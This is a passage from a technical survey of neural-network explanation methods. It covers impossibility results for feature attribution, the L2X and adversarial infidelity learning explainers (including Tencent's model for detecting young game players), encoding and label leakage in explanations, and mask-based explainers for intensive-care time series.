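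The general theorem treats the user's conclusion as a hypothesis test, such as between "the output rises" and "the output falls". For any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution, the guaranteed rate of correct detections plus the guaranteed rate of correct rejections is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. A positive score therefore does not imply that increasing the input will increase the output, nor does a score of zero imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect.

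The theorem concerns guarantees over all models in the class, so a method could still work well on the networks that training usually produces. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, none of them LSTMs, on each of five tabular and three image datasets and tested the methods on both kinds of question. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but they were also near chance on images.

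The theorem also does not cover every method or question in the earlier cases. It does not apply to CD, whose word scores need not add up to the output, though this is no evidence in CD's favour. Nor does it apply to the gradient when changes are sufficiently small, because the gradient measures the local slope. Deleting a whole word is not a small change, so the theorem does not directly rule out using an attribution to predict the effect. But interactions between inputs can still make the prediction wrong. In $x_1x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and deletion setting an input to 0, each input has a Shapley value of 1/2, but deleting either one lowers the output by 1.

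*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a related conclusion using simpler functions. It proves that scoring each input separately can fail even with only one group of correlated inputs, and that scoring groups of inputs can succeed where separate scores fail. The interaction term in the first example worked for the same reason.

Bilodeau and colleagues' way out is to state the question precisely and put it to the model directly. To find out whether a small change in an input matters, try several values within the range and see whether the output moves. If there is a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change, $n$ random trials detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$ with probability at least

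$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never report an effect that does not exist. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number rises to about 20,000, because the trials must cover every combination.

The theorem does not apply to this test because the test measures the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood directly, instead of inferring it from a single number that also depends on a distant baseline. The result holds only for the kind of change tested. A hospital could measure whether slightly lower blood pressure readings would cancel an alarm, but it would need new trials to learn whether a missing hour of readings would do the same.

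## Recognising young players from phone sensors: adversarial infidelity learning

Removing inputs can also guide the training of an explanation method. In *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained a network to select the inputs that another network relies on. Four of the five researchers worked at Tencent, and they applied the method to an LSTM that recognises young players of the company's mobile game *Honor of Kings*. The LSTM uses readings from the phone's motion sensors and touchscreen to predict whether the player is 17 or under. Few people could say which of these readings should matter, so trust in the explanation has to come from how the researchers trained and tested the explainer.

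### Learning to select inputs

The Tencent method builds on L2X, which *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced for explaining any classifier. L2X adds two networks to the trained model. The *explainer* takes the whole input and picks a fixed number of parts, such as ten words. The *approximator* is trained to predict the model's output from those parts alone. The two networks are trained together, so the explainer learns to pick the parts that make the output easiest to predict.

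The explainer's goal is to maximise the mutual information between the selected inputs $x_S$ and the model's output $y$:

$$I(x_S; y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x_S, y)}{p(x_S)\,p(y)}\right]$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the model outputs "positive" half the time, a selection that always determines the output carries 1 bit of information about it, and one that leaves the odds at fifty-fifty carries none.

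Computing this exactly would require the true probability $p(y \mid x_S)$ for every possible selection. The approximator's estimate, $q(y \mid x_S)$, gives a lower bound instead, because on average $\log q$ cannot exceed $\log p$. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only when the approximator has learned the true conditional distribution.

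Picking an input is an all-or-nothing choice, and gradients cannot pass through it. L2X therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax trick during training. The explainer gives each input a score $z_j$, and the scores add up to 1. Random noise $\xi_j$ is added to the logarithm of each score, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp((\log z_j + \xi_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{i}\exp((\log z_i + \xi_i)/\tau)}$$

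Suppose three inputs have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. With a temperature $\tau$ of 0.5, the weights are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.004. With a temperature of 0.1, they are 0.11, 0.89 and 0, which is close to selecting only the second input. To select $k$ inputs, the method draws $k$ sets of weights and keeps the largest weight for each input. After training, the explainer adds no noise and returns the $k$ inputs with the highest scores.

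Explaining a new example takes one pass through the explainer, while LIME and SHAP need thousands of runs of the original model. Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews from IMDB. They replaced all but ten words of each review with zeros, and a convolutional network, which detects short word patterns anywhere in the text, still gave its original answer for 90.8% of reviews. People who saw only the ten words guessed the network's answer 84.4% of the time.

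The researchers also explained the predictions of a hierarchical LSTM, in which one LSTM processes the words of each sentence and another processes the resulting sentence vectors. Given only one selected sentence, the network gave the same answer for about 84% of reviews, and people guessed that answer from the sentence for 77.4%.

### A mask that gives away the answer

The explainer receives the whole input, so it can compute the answer itself and pass it to the approximator through its choice of inputs. Liang and colleagues describe an explainer that hides the first half of the inputs in positive examples and the second half in negative ones. The approximator can then predict perfectly from which half is missing, without using any input values, and the selected half need not contain anything the model used. They call this a combinatorial shortcut, while other researchers call it encoding.

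In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to explain images of handwritten digits with one pixel each. No single pixel can distinguish ten digits, but the approximator identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time because the position of the selected pixel encoded it. They also proved that when the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimum of joint training with a penalty on the number of selected features selects at most one feature per example.

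Retraining a network on the selected inputs does not expose the problem, because the new network can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs. Each input has an even chance of being kept, whatever the image shows, so which inputs are missing carries no information about the digit. When EVAL-X received the single pixels that L2X selected, its accuracy was 11.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

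### An opponent that reads the leftovers

Liang and colleagues try to prevent shortcuts by also looking at the inputs the explainer leaves out, $x_{\bar S}$. If the explainer has found what matters, the rest should say little about the model's output. Their objective is

$$\max_S \; I(x_S; y) - I(x_{\bar S}; y)$$

A made-up example shows why the second term helps. Suppose every film review contains the words "great" and "dull" and a star rating, and the model uses only the rating, answering "positive" half the time. An explainer that may keep one item could keep "great" for positive answers and "dull" for negative ones. The selection then carries 1 bit of information about the answer, but so do the leftovers, which include the rating, and the objective is 0. If the explainer keeps the rating instead, the selection carries 1 bit and the leftovers carry none, so the objective is 1. The objective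 therefore favours the item the model used, whereas L2X's objective would have scored the two selections equally.

Training uses three networks besides the model, and repeats these steps:

1. The model computes its output $y$ for an input $x$.
2. The explainer reads both $x$ and $y$, scores every input, and produces a mask $v$ by Gumbel-softmax sampling.
3. One approximator predicts $y$ from the selected inputs, $x \odot v$, with an error of $L_s$. The adversarial approximator predicts $y$ from the leftovers, $x \odot (1 - v)$, with an error of $L_u$.
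4. The two approximators adjust their weights to lower $L_s + L_u$.
5. The explainer adjusts its weights to lower $L_s - L_u$, which helps the first approximator and hinders the second.

In adversarial infidelity learning (AIL), the explainer tries to increase "infidelity", meaning the failure to reproduce the model's output from the features it did not select. The infidelity score of Yeh and colleagues is a different measure. It is the error of an attribution's predictions, so a good attribution has a low score.

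According to the appendix, step 5 works slightly differently in the code when the loss is cross-entropy. The explainer lowers the adversary's error measured against the reversed answer, $1 - y$, instead of directly raising the adversary's error. If the LSTM has classified a player as young, the explainer's loss falls when the adversary predicts "adult". Each step therefore favours leaving behind inputs that point to the opposite class, not just uninformative ones. The adversary can learn to correct for this, but the original model is fixed, so these inputs may shift its prediction towards the wrong class.

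Two further parts of the method speed up or steer the learning. The explainer receives the model's output as an extra input, because a mask computed from $x$ alone might have little to do with the model. Early in training, the method also blends the explainer's scores with those from gradient times input, a quick existing method. Liang and colleagues call this a warm start. The weight of the gradient-times-input scores is $1/(m+1)$ after $m$ rounds through the data, so it falls from a half after one round to a tenth after nine.

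### How much the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 shows that an explainer reaches the best possible value of the ideal objective by choosing, for each example, the set of inputs that maximises the expected value of $\log p(y \mid x_S) - \log p(y \mid x_{\bar S})$. This turns a goal for the whole dataset into a rule for single examples. The theorem does not show that training finds this rule, or that the chosen inputs are the ones the model used. For instance, two drug names that always appear together, as in the retraining example, are equally informative about the output even if the model uses only one.

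The theorem also assumes that the approximator predicts from the selected values alone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it actually learns $p(y \mid x_S, v)$, which includes the mask $v$. Access to the mask makes shortcuts possible, and Theorem 2 is meant to address them. It states that for the problem being optimised, "the independence between v and y is encouraged". If the mask and output were fully independent, the mask alone could not reveal the answer.

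"Encouraged" is a weak claim for a theorem, and the proof is weaker still. It shows that the explainer lowers the information that the leftovers and their mask carry about the output. It then assumes that lowering this information encourages independence, and derives the independence of the mask from that assumption. Independence would follow if the information fell to zero, but in the experiments it stayed well above that.

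### The game data

The dataset contains 100 million samples from 5 million players. Each sample covers three 2-second stretches of play, in chronological order but not always consecutive. Each stretch is described by 643 numbers computed from motion-sensor and touchscreen data, so a sample has 1,929. The model, the explainer and the approximators are all stacked LSTMs, in which one LSTM layer feeds the next. The model's accuracy was 90.16%.

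The explainer selected 10% of the inputs. Liang and colleagues then measured how often the LSTM still gave its original answer with the other inputs set to zero, and how often a new network trained on the masked inputs gave that same answer.

| Inputs kept | Original LSTM | Newly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| The selected 10% | 95.68% | 95.33% |
| The other 90% | 82.24% | 82.37% |

The similar figures in the first row suggest that the explainer did not rely on a code in the mask. Such a code would help a network trained to use it, but the original LSTM was trained without masks. If the explainer had relied on a code, the new network should have done much better than the LSTM.

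The second row is hard to interpret because neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many samples came from young players. If the LSTM classifies 82% of samples as adult, a network that always answers "adult" would match it 82% of the time without any input, and the unselected inputs would be worthless, as the researchers hoped. If the LSTM's answers are evenly split, 82% agreement means that the unselected inputs still contain most of the information needed. The interpretation of the 95.68% also depends on this split. Compared with always guessing the more common answer, the selected inputs would remove 91% of the disagreements if the split is even and 76% if it is 82% to 18%.

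The paper gives no results for other methods on this dataset or for a random 10% of inputs. Many of the 643 numbers are likely to overlap, since they describe the same few seconds of movement in both time and frequency. A random tenth might therefore preserve the LSTM's answer fairly often. Agreement also measures only whether the final answer stays the same, so it misses changes in probability that don't alter the answer.

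Liang and colleagues report a very low sensitivity of 0.18%, but a mask that is nearly the same for everybody would also have low sensitivity. Sensitivity was also low on pictures of clothing, where they note that their method "focuses on relatively fixed local regions".

The paper illustrates the result with two samples. It describes the teenager as starting with a complex, excited action and ending with a monotonous one, and the adult as casually flipping the phone at first and ending with a skilled action. These are interpretations made after seeing the highlighted readings, and nobody tested whether excitement or skill affects the LSTM's prediction. A small part of the data is usually enough to produce the same decision. A company deciding whether to treat an account as a child's can use this finding to check the system, but it does not yet provide a reason that the company could give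 the player.

### Ten words from a film review

The review experiment includes the comparisons missing from the game data, but its model is again a convolutional network like Chen and colleagues'. The network classified 88.60% of test reviews correctly. Each method selected ten words per review, and the table shows the percentage of reviews for which the network's original answer could be recovered. VIBI is a variant of L2X that favours brief explanations, and CXPlain is a trained explainer that also uses the true labels.

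| Method | Model, ten words | Model, other words | New network, ten words | New network, other words | People, ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIL | 98.48 | 59.05 | 98.70 | 81.83 | 92.98 |
| VIBI | 90.79 | 80.36 | 90.12 | 82.57 | 84.33 |
| CXPlain | 90.60 | 80.01 | 90.70 | 83.04 | 84.97 |
| LIME | 89.75 | 82.13 | 88.53 | 82.96 | 83.98 |
| L2X | 89.23 | 82.90 | 89.05 | 83.81 | 83.49 |
| Gradient times input | 87.31 | 86.25 | 87.88 | 83.86 | 78.23 |
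| SHAP | 50.17 | 99.16 | 50.24 | 99.50 | 53.22 |

AIL has the best result in every column. It beats VIBI by nearly 8 points on the main measure and leaves less than a sixth as many disagreements. SHAP does no better than chance, possibly because it had too few samples.

The paper gives too little attention to its results for a new network trained on the unselected words. AIL trains the explainer to make these words uninformative, yet the new network recovered the answer from them 81.83% of the time, only 2 points less than with L2X. The average review has 231 words and expresses its verdict in many ways, so removing ten words cannot erase it. The original model's agreement on the remaining words did fall sharply, from 82.90% to 59.05%, even though those words were still nearly as informative to a network trained on them.

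The human readers, 20 Tencent employees, judged 500 reviews from the selected words. Their score of 92.98% shows that people can tell from those words what the model answered, which is evidence of plausibility.

Liang and colleagues also ran two randomisation checks, one on the model and one on the data, and compared the masks before and after. The cosine similarity was 9.39% for the model check and 10.25% for the data check. For two masks of ten words each, the cosine is the number of shared words divided by ten, so on average the masks shared about one word. The explanations therefore change with the model, but the explainer receives the model's output, so its choices would change with that output even if it had no other information about the model. Two explainers trained separately on the *same* model might also share few words, since many sets of ten words can support a prediction. Their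 overlap would be the right baseline for the 9.39%.

### Taking the method apart

Liang and colleagues then removed one component at a time and repeated the review experiment.

| Version | Model, ten words | Model, other words | New network, ten words | New network, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.48 | 59.05 | 98.70 | 81.83 |
| Without the model's output as input | 92.47 | 54.28 | 91.99 | 79.82 |
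| Without the adversary | 78.31 | 97.62 | 99.33 | 94.42 |
| Without the warm start | 98.38 | 60.22 | 98.97 | 81.07 |

The third row, without the adversary, looks like a shortcut. A network trained on the ten selected words recovers the answer 99.33% of the time, better than with the full method, but the original model reaches only 78.31% on the same words. When those words are deleted, the original model keeps its answer in 97.62% of reviews, so it can hardly have depended on them.

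A gap of this kind can arise without a shortcut. On the pictures of clothing, plain gradients produced an even larger gap, 58.60% for the model against 93.70% for the new network, although they had not been trained to pass on a code. The model probably performed poorly on pictures that were mostly blank. That explanation is less likely for the reviews, because the gap was under 1.3 points for every other method in the table above.

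The ablation also shows that the shortcut comes from giving the explainer the model's output. L2X has no adversary either, but its explainer does not receive that output, and its two figures are almost equal.

| | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Output hidden from the explainer | 89.23 / 89.05 (L2X) | 92.47 / 91.99 |
| Output given to the explainer | 78.31 / 99.33 | 98.48 / 98.70 |

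In each cell, the first figure is for the model and the second for the new network, both on the ten selected words. L2X also lacks the warm start, but that made almost no difference to the final scores. The adversary adds about 3 points when the output is hidden from the explainer and 20 when it is given, so in this experiment it mostly corrects for the harm done by giving the explainer the output.

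Yu, Chang and colleagues had already found the same pattern in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). They worked on rationale selection, in which one network picks words and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The two networks together form the classifier, so this is not post-hoc explanation. Yu and colleagues warned that a selector given the likely label could simply pick a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. To counter this, they added complement control, a third network that tries to predict the label from the unselected words. Liang and colleagues cite this work and say their own version is meant to explain existing models.

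On beer reviews, with LSTMs in all the roles, Yu and colleagues compared four versions. The table gives the percentage of labels predicted correctly.

| Version | From selected words | From unselected words |
|---|---|---|
| Selector and classifier only | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| With complement control | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Selector given the predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Both | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Giving the selector the label raised accuracy to 87.1%, the same as with the full text, but almost as much information stayed outside the selection. On longer reviews in which people had marked the relevant sentences, 86% of the words chosen by the basic selector fell within the marked passages. This dropped to 68% when the selector was given the label, and complement control restored it to 86%. The results agree across two teams, two kinds of network and two sets of reviews, so it is fairly safe to say that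 a selector given the label needs an adversary.

### Words that support the answer

The adversary removes the crude shortcut but may leave a subtler one. In the full method, giving the explainer the output raises the model's agreement on ten words from 92.47% to 98.48%. Agreement on the other words also rises, from 54.28% to 59.05% for the model and from 79.82% to 81.83% for the new network, so those words hold slightly more information than before. If the extra 6 points came from finding the words that mattered most, one would expect the remaining words to become less informative.

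Perhaps the explainer uses the answer to choose words that agree with it. Take a model that adds up word values, and two reviews:

- "great" (+2), "slow" (−2) and "funny" (+1), for a total of +1 and a positive answer
- "great" (+2), "slow" (−2) and "loud" (−1), for a total of −1 and a negative answer

An explainer that has access to the model's answer and may keep one word can keep "great" in the first review and "slow" in the second. The model gives its original answer on each of these words alone and the opposite answer on the other two words, so both removal tests give a perfect result. People would also guess the model's answers from the kept words. But "great" and "slow" had the same values in both reviews and cancelled out, so the difference between the answers came from "funny" and "loud".

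A fully trained adversary could expose a problem with this choice. It would learn that "slow" with "funny" means positive and "great" with "loud" means negative, so the leftover words would still carry 1 bit of information about the label. Keeping "funny" and "loud" would leave only "great" and "slow", which reveal nothing about it. In the real experiment, the leftovers also misled the model while remaining informative to a trained network. One-sided selection would produce that result, but so would the reversed target in the explainer's training, and removing ten important words could too, so the figures are suggestive at most.

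It is reasonable to give the explainer the model's output, because the task is to explain an output the model has already produced. Gradient methods also start from a chosen class, and someone who asks why a review was classified as positive may want the evidence in favour. Hiding the output would not rule out leakage either, because the explainer can predict the answer from the full input, as L2X did with its single pixels. But evidence in favour is only part of an explanation. A reader shown ten positive words cannot tell whether they were the only evidence or whether they outweighed ten negative ones.

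*Don't be fooled* (2023) calls the general problem "label leakage". It explicitly treats an attribution as a function of both the input and the label, and scores it with a separate surrogate model trained on masked inputs. A more direct test for the Tencent explainer is to give it the wrong answer on purpose. If the explainer is given the wrong answer "negative" and the model then predicts "negative" from the ten words the explainer selects, those words reflect the answer supplied and not the reasons for the original prediction.

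### Inputs that switch others on

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) offers a definition that covers all these cases. An explanation encodes if the explainer's choice of which values to show gives information about the answer beyond what the values themselves give. In the paper's medical example, an explainer shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. The choice to show height therefore gives a great deal of information about pneumonia, even though height itself gives none. The explanation of the two short reviews above also encodes, because "great" occurs in both but its selection reveals the answer.

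The definition also covers inputs that determine which other inputs matter. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, heart imaging is informative about the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explainer could show one image or the other and leave out troponin. LSTM gates can let one input control whether others matter in this way, as with the moneybag and the coins.

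Puli and colleagues use three random switches, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answer usually equals $a$ when $c$ is 1, and $b$ when $c$ is 0. If we drop the "usually" and make the rule exact, the AIL objective is easy to calculate, in bits:

| Inputs selected | In the selection | In the leftovers | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ when $c = 1$, $b$ when $c = 0$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
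| Always $a$ | 0.19 | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| Always $c$ | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| The active switch together with $c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first explanation encodes, because the value of $a$ alone predicts the answer 75% of the time, and the answer becomes certain only when we also know that the explainer chose $a$. Yet the objective gives this explanation the highest possible score, the same as the one that includes $c$. The mask is also independent of the answer, because $c$ is. Theorem 2 would therefore be fully satisfied, even though the explanation would leave out an input that affected every prediction. If the explainer has to select two inputs, it scores best by including $c$, so the danger is greatest when it can select very few inputs.

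Puli and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ROAR and for another test that removes the selected inputs. Both tests give the encoding explanation their best score because, once the active switch is removed, the remaining inputs contain no information about the answer. An adversary that uses the remaining inputs fails to detect the encoding for the same reason.

EVAL-X does better but is still inadequate. An explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but an explainer that may select only one input cannot reach that score. Under that limit, the encoding explanation scores higher than always selecting $c$, because the value of $a$ or $b$ predicts the answer better than chance. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* had already questioned the measure by optimising explanations for a high EVAL-X score.

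Jethani and colleagues also turned their evaluator into an explanation method, REAL-X. Its approximator learns only from random masks, so it cannot adapt to a code in the explainer's selections. On three artificial datasets with a switching input, REAL-X selected that input every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. However, up to 10.7% of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant inputs, compared with 1.3% for one of its rivals. When two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 and L2X came last with 3.57. The radiologists judged whether the selected areas would suffice for a diagnosis, so their rankings again measure plausibility.

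Puli and colleagues propose their own score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. It builds on the mutual information between the selection and the answer, given the selected values, which is zero only if the explanation does not encode. They used it to detect encoding in explanations that large language models had written for the sentiment of film reviews. For the young players, the equivalent check would be to find samples with the same values for a given set of sensor readings, and test whether the LSTM's answers differ between samples where the explainer selected that set and samples where it selected another.

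## Intensive care records: learning which measurements at which hours matter

The Tencent explainer learned from many samples and could then select inputs for a new player in one pass. Most research on explaining intensive-care predictions instead works on one patient's record at a time, by hiding measurements or fitting a mask to that record alone. The usual data come from MIMIC-III, which covers about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and was also the source of the anaemia and diabetes records in the retraining tests. A typical network reads 48 hours of vital signs and laboratory results and predicts whether the patient will die.

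In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) used 31 variables over 48 hours, which makes 1,488 inputs per patient. The methods below score every variable at every hour. With only one score per variable, a doctor could not tell whether the low blood pressure at admission or the one this morning raised the predicted risk, and with only one score per hour, the doctor could not separate the effect of blood pressure from that of the network's other inputs at that hour.

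Researchers fill in many of these inputs themselves. When a laboratory value is missing, they commonly repeat the last one. If a nurse draws blood at hours 6 and 20, the lactate values for hours 7 to 19 are copies of the hour 6 value. An explanation may then highlight lactate at hour 15, even though nobody measured it at that hour.

Most of the networks in these studies are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but merge the memory and the hidden state and use two gates instead of three. There are few results for LSTMs, and they do not always agree with the results for GRUs.

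### Gradients that fade with time

In an LSTM, the first hour can reach the last through the memory, and each forget gate along the way scales its influence. If we ignore the effects that pass through the gates themselves, the gradient for one memory cell is

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} \approx \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

If every forget gate is 0.98, a change in the memory at hour 1 still has 39 per cent of its effect at hour 48. Only 0.003 per cent remains if the gates are 0.8, so gradient methods give early hours scores close to zero. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues called this "vanishing saliency" in 2019 and proposed a change to the network to reduce it.

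A faded gradient is correct if the forget gates have erased the first hour, because that hour no longer affects the prediction. The gradient misleads when an early reading put the network into a lasting state. Suppose a lactate of 6 at hour 2 makes the network store a high-risk signal, and a lactate of 5.9 would have done the same. The gradient at hour 2 is nearly zero, although the prediction would be very different without the reading.

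In a 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues found that standard attribution methods often failed to identify the important variables at the important times. They proposed temporal saliency rescaling, which scores the time steps first and then the variables within each step. Their finding prompted several methods designed for time series.

### FIT: does one measurement explain the change in risk?

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, start from the moment when new measurements arrive and the predicted risk changes. Their method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), measures how much of that change one measurement could explain by itself. For a set of variables $S$ at hour $t$:

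$$I(S,t) = \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The first term measures the whole change in the prediction at hour $t$, and the second measures what remains unexplained when the network receives only the new values in $S$.

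Suppose the predicted risk of death rises from 0.20 to 0.60 at some hour, a divergence of 0.382. With only the new lactate value, the network would predict 0.50, which leaves a divergence of 0.020, so lactate scores 0.382 − 0.020 = 0.362. With only the new heart rate, it would predict 0.15, which is further from 0.60 than 0.20 is, so heart rate scores −0.148.

The network cannot run with the other variables missing, so a second network, the generator, fills them in by sampling values consistent with the patient's history and the measurements in $S$. FIT's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of these samples. On one synthetic dataset, it located the important inputs with an AUC of 0.72, but only 0.53, close to chance, when the previous values replaced the samples.

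The samples also raise the old question of whether an explanation should follow the data or the model. Suppose a network uses systolic blood pressure and ignores diastolic. The generator can estimate the new systolic reading from the new diastolic one, so the network's prediction moves in the right direction and FIT credits diastolic pressure. This credit fairly reflects that diastolic pressure is informative, but it misrepresents the network's computation, which ignores diastolic pressure.

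FIT passed a check that was missing from the 2018 tests of contextual decomposition. Its scores changed when Tonekaboni and colleagues randomised the network's weights. It can also score several variables together, which matters when heart rate and blood pressure are alarming only in combination. However, it is slower than integrated gradients, taking 353 seconds to score 200 patients compared with 126.

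### WinIT: effects that arrive late

FIT compares predictions at the hour when a measurement arrives. If a reading changes the predicted risk two hours later, the first term of the formula is near zero and the reading gets no credit. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) introduces Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT), which is designed to find such delayed effects.

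WinIT hides a variable from hour $a$ to hour $b$, with a generator supplying replacements, and measures how far the prediction at hour $b$ moves. Call this distance $i_a^b$. The importance of the single reading at hour $a$ is the difference between hiding the variable from that hour and hiding it from the next:

$$I(a,b) = i_a^b - i_{a+1}^b$$

Suppose a spike in heart rate at hour 5 raises the risk at hour 7. Hiding hours 5 to 7 changes the prediction by 0.6, and hiding only hours 6 and 7 doesn't change it, so hour 5 scores 0.6. Hiding hours 4 to 7 also changes it by 0.6, the same as hiding hours 5 to 7, so hour 4 scores zero. The final score averages the effects over a window of later predictions, usually ten hours long.

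Hiding the whole stretch matters because, if only the reading at hour 5 were hidden, the network could often infer it from hour 6. The generator replaces only the variable under test, so a variable that the network doesn't use gets a score of zero. However, a ten-hour window misses any influence of hour 2 on the prediction at hour 48.

Leung and colleagues tested this on synthetic series in which a spike in one variable changes the label. They trained a GRU and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

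| Method | Label changes at once | Label changes two steps later |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 |

FIT's collapse follows directly from its definition, and Tonekaboni and colleagues had named delayed effects as an extension outside the scope of their work.

### Dynamask: fitting a mask to one patient

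Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, does not score readings one at a time. It looks for a small set of readings that together preserve the prediction. Each reading $x_{t,i}$ has a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it. One version replaces it with $\mu_{t,i}$, the patient's own average for that variable over the surrounding hours:

$$\tilde{x}_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

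The mask starts out undecided, and gradient descent adjusts it to minimise three quantities:

$$\underbrace{\mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)}_{\text{change in prediction}} + \lambda_a \underbrace{\|\text{sort}(m) - r_a\|^2}_{\text{size}} + \lambda_c \underbrace{\sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|}_{\text{jumps over time}}$$

The vector $r_a$ contains ones for the fraction $a$ of readings that the user wants to keep and zeros for the rest. The size penalty therefore pushes the mask towards the right number of ones and away from values between zero and one.

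A made-up patient with two variables and three hours shows how the penalties interact. The heart rate is 1 in standardised units at all three hours, above the population average of 0. The lactate is 0, 1 and 5, with an average of 2. For simplicity, the average covers all three hours. The model adds twice the last heart rate to the last lactate, which gives 7.

If the mask may keep one reading in six, keeping the last lactate leaves the output at 7, because the heart rate's replacement is 1, the same as its real value. Keeping the last heart rate instead gives $2 + 2 = 4$, a squared error of 9. A mask value of 0.5 on the last lactate would give 5.5, with a squared error of 2.25 and a size penalty of 0.25.

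Now let the mask keep two readings. The table also shows the errors when zero, the population average, replaces the missing readings.

| Readings kept | Error, patient's average | Error, zeros | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last lactate | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Last heart rate | 9 | 25 | 1 |
| Last two lactates | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Last lactate and last heart rate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model used exactly the two readings in the bottom row. With the patient's average as the replacement value, that mask preserves the output no better than the last two lactates do, and it has one more jump. Dynamask would therefore choose the two lactates, one of which the model ignores. It misses the heart rate because the heart rate is constant, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. This is a serious weakness in intensive care, where a patient may have a dangerous value for the whole 48 hours. With zeros as the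 replacement value, Dynamask finds the heart rate, provided that the jump penalty $\lambda_c$ is below 4.

Crabbé and van der Schaar first tested Dynamask on a known formula instead of a network. The formula summed the squares of a few relevant inputs among 2,500. They measured precision, the share of highlighted inputs that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant inputs that are highlighted, over a range of cut-offs and reported the area under each curve. Every method scored at least 0.99 for precision. When only a few variables were relevant, Dynamask scored 0.58 for recall and occlusion scored 0.14.

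The gap in recall is weaker evidence than it seems. In a sum of squares, an input of 2 contributes 4 and an input of 0.1 contributes 0.01. Occlusion gives the small input a small score, which falls below most cut-offs and lowers recall. Dynamask tends to give both inputs a score near 1. Dynamask is better for a reader who wants a list of the relevant inputs, but occlusion's graded scores describe the formula more accurately. Two other measures in the paper, mask information and mask entropy, also reward scores close to 0 or 1.

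### Learning what to put in the gaps

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, argues that nearby hours are often a poor source of replacements. If a series has a regular spike every ten hours, smoothing one away produces an unusual record and makes an ordinary spike look important. The right replacement would be another ordinary spike. He therefore trains a small network, NN, to produce the replacements along with the mask:

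$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \text{NN}(x)$$
$$\min_{m,\,\text{NN}}\ \lambda_1\|m\|_1 + \lambda_2\|\text{NN}(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term limits how many readings the mask keeps, and the last preserves the prediction. Without the middle term, NN could copy the original record, so even an empty mask would preserve the prediction perfectly. The middle term pulls the replacements towards zero unless another value helps preserve the prediction. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because NN receives the entire record and could still put evidence from it into the replacements, much as an explainer can pass on an answer through a combinatorial shortcut.

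Two methods from 2024 change other parts of this scheme. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), known as ContraLSP, keeps the general form $m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \varphi(x)$ but trains $\varphi$ by contrastive learning. Training moves each record's replacements towards those of contrasting records while keeping them within the range of the data, and each patient gets a separate sparse mask. If the contrasting records belong to survivors, a high score means that the prediction would differ if this reading looked like a survivor's, rather than if it were missing.

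*TimeX++* (2024) trains one explainer for all records, as L2X does, and uses the information bottleneck principle. In its general form, the principle chooses a reduced record $x'$ to maximise

$$I(x'; y) - \beta\, I(x'; x)$$

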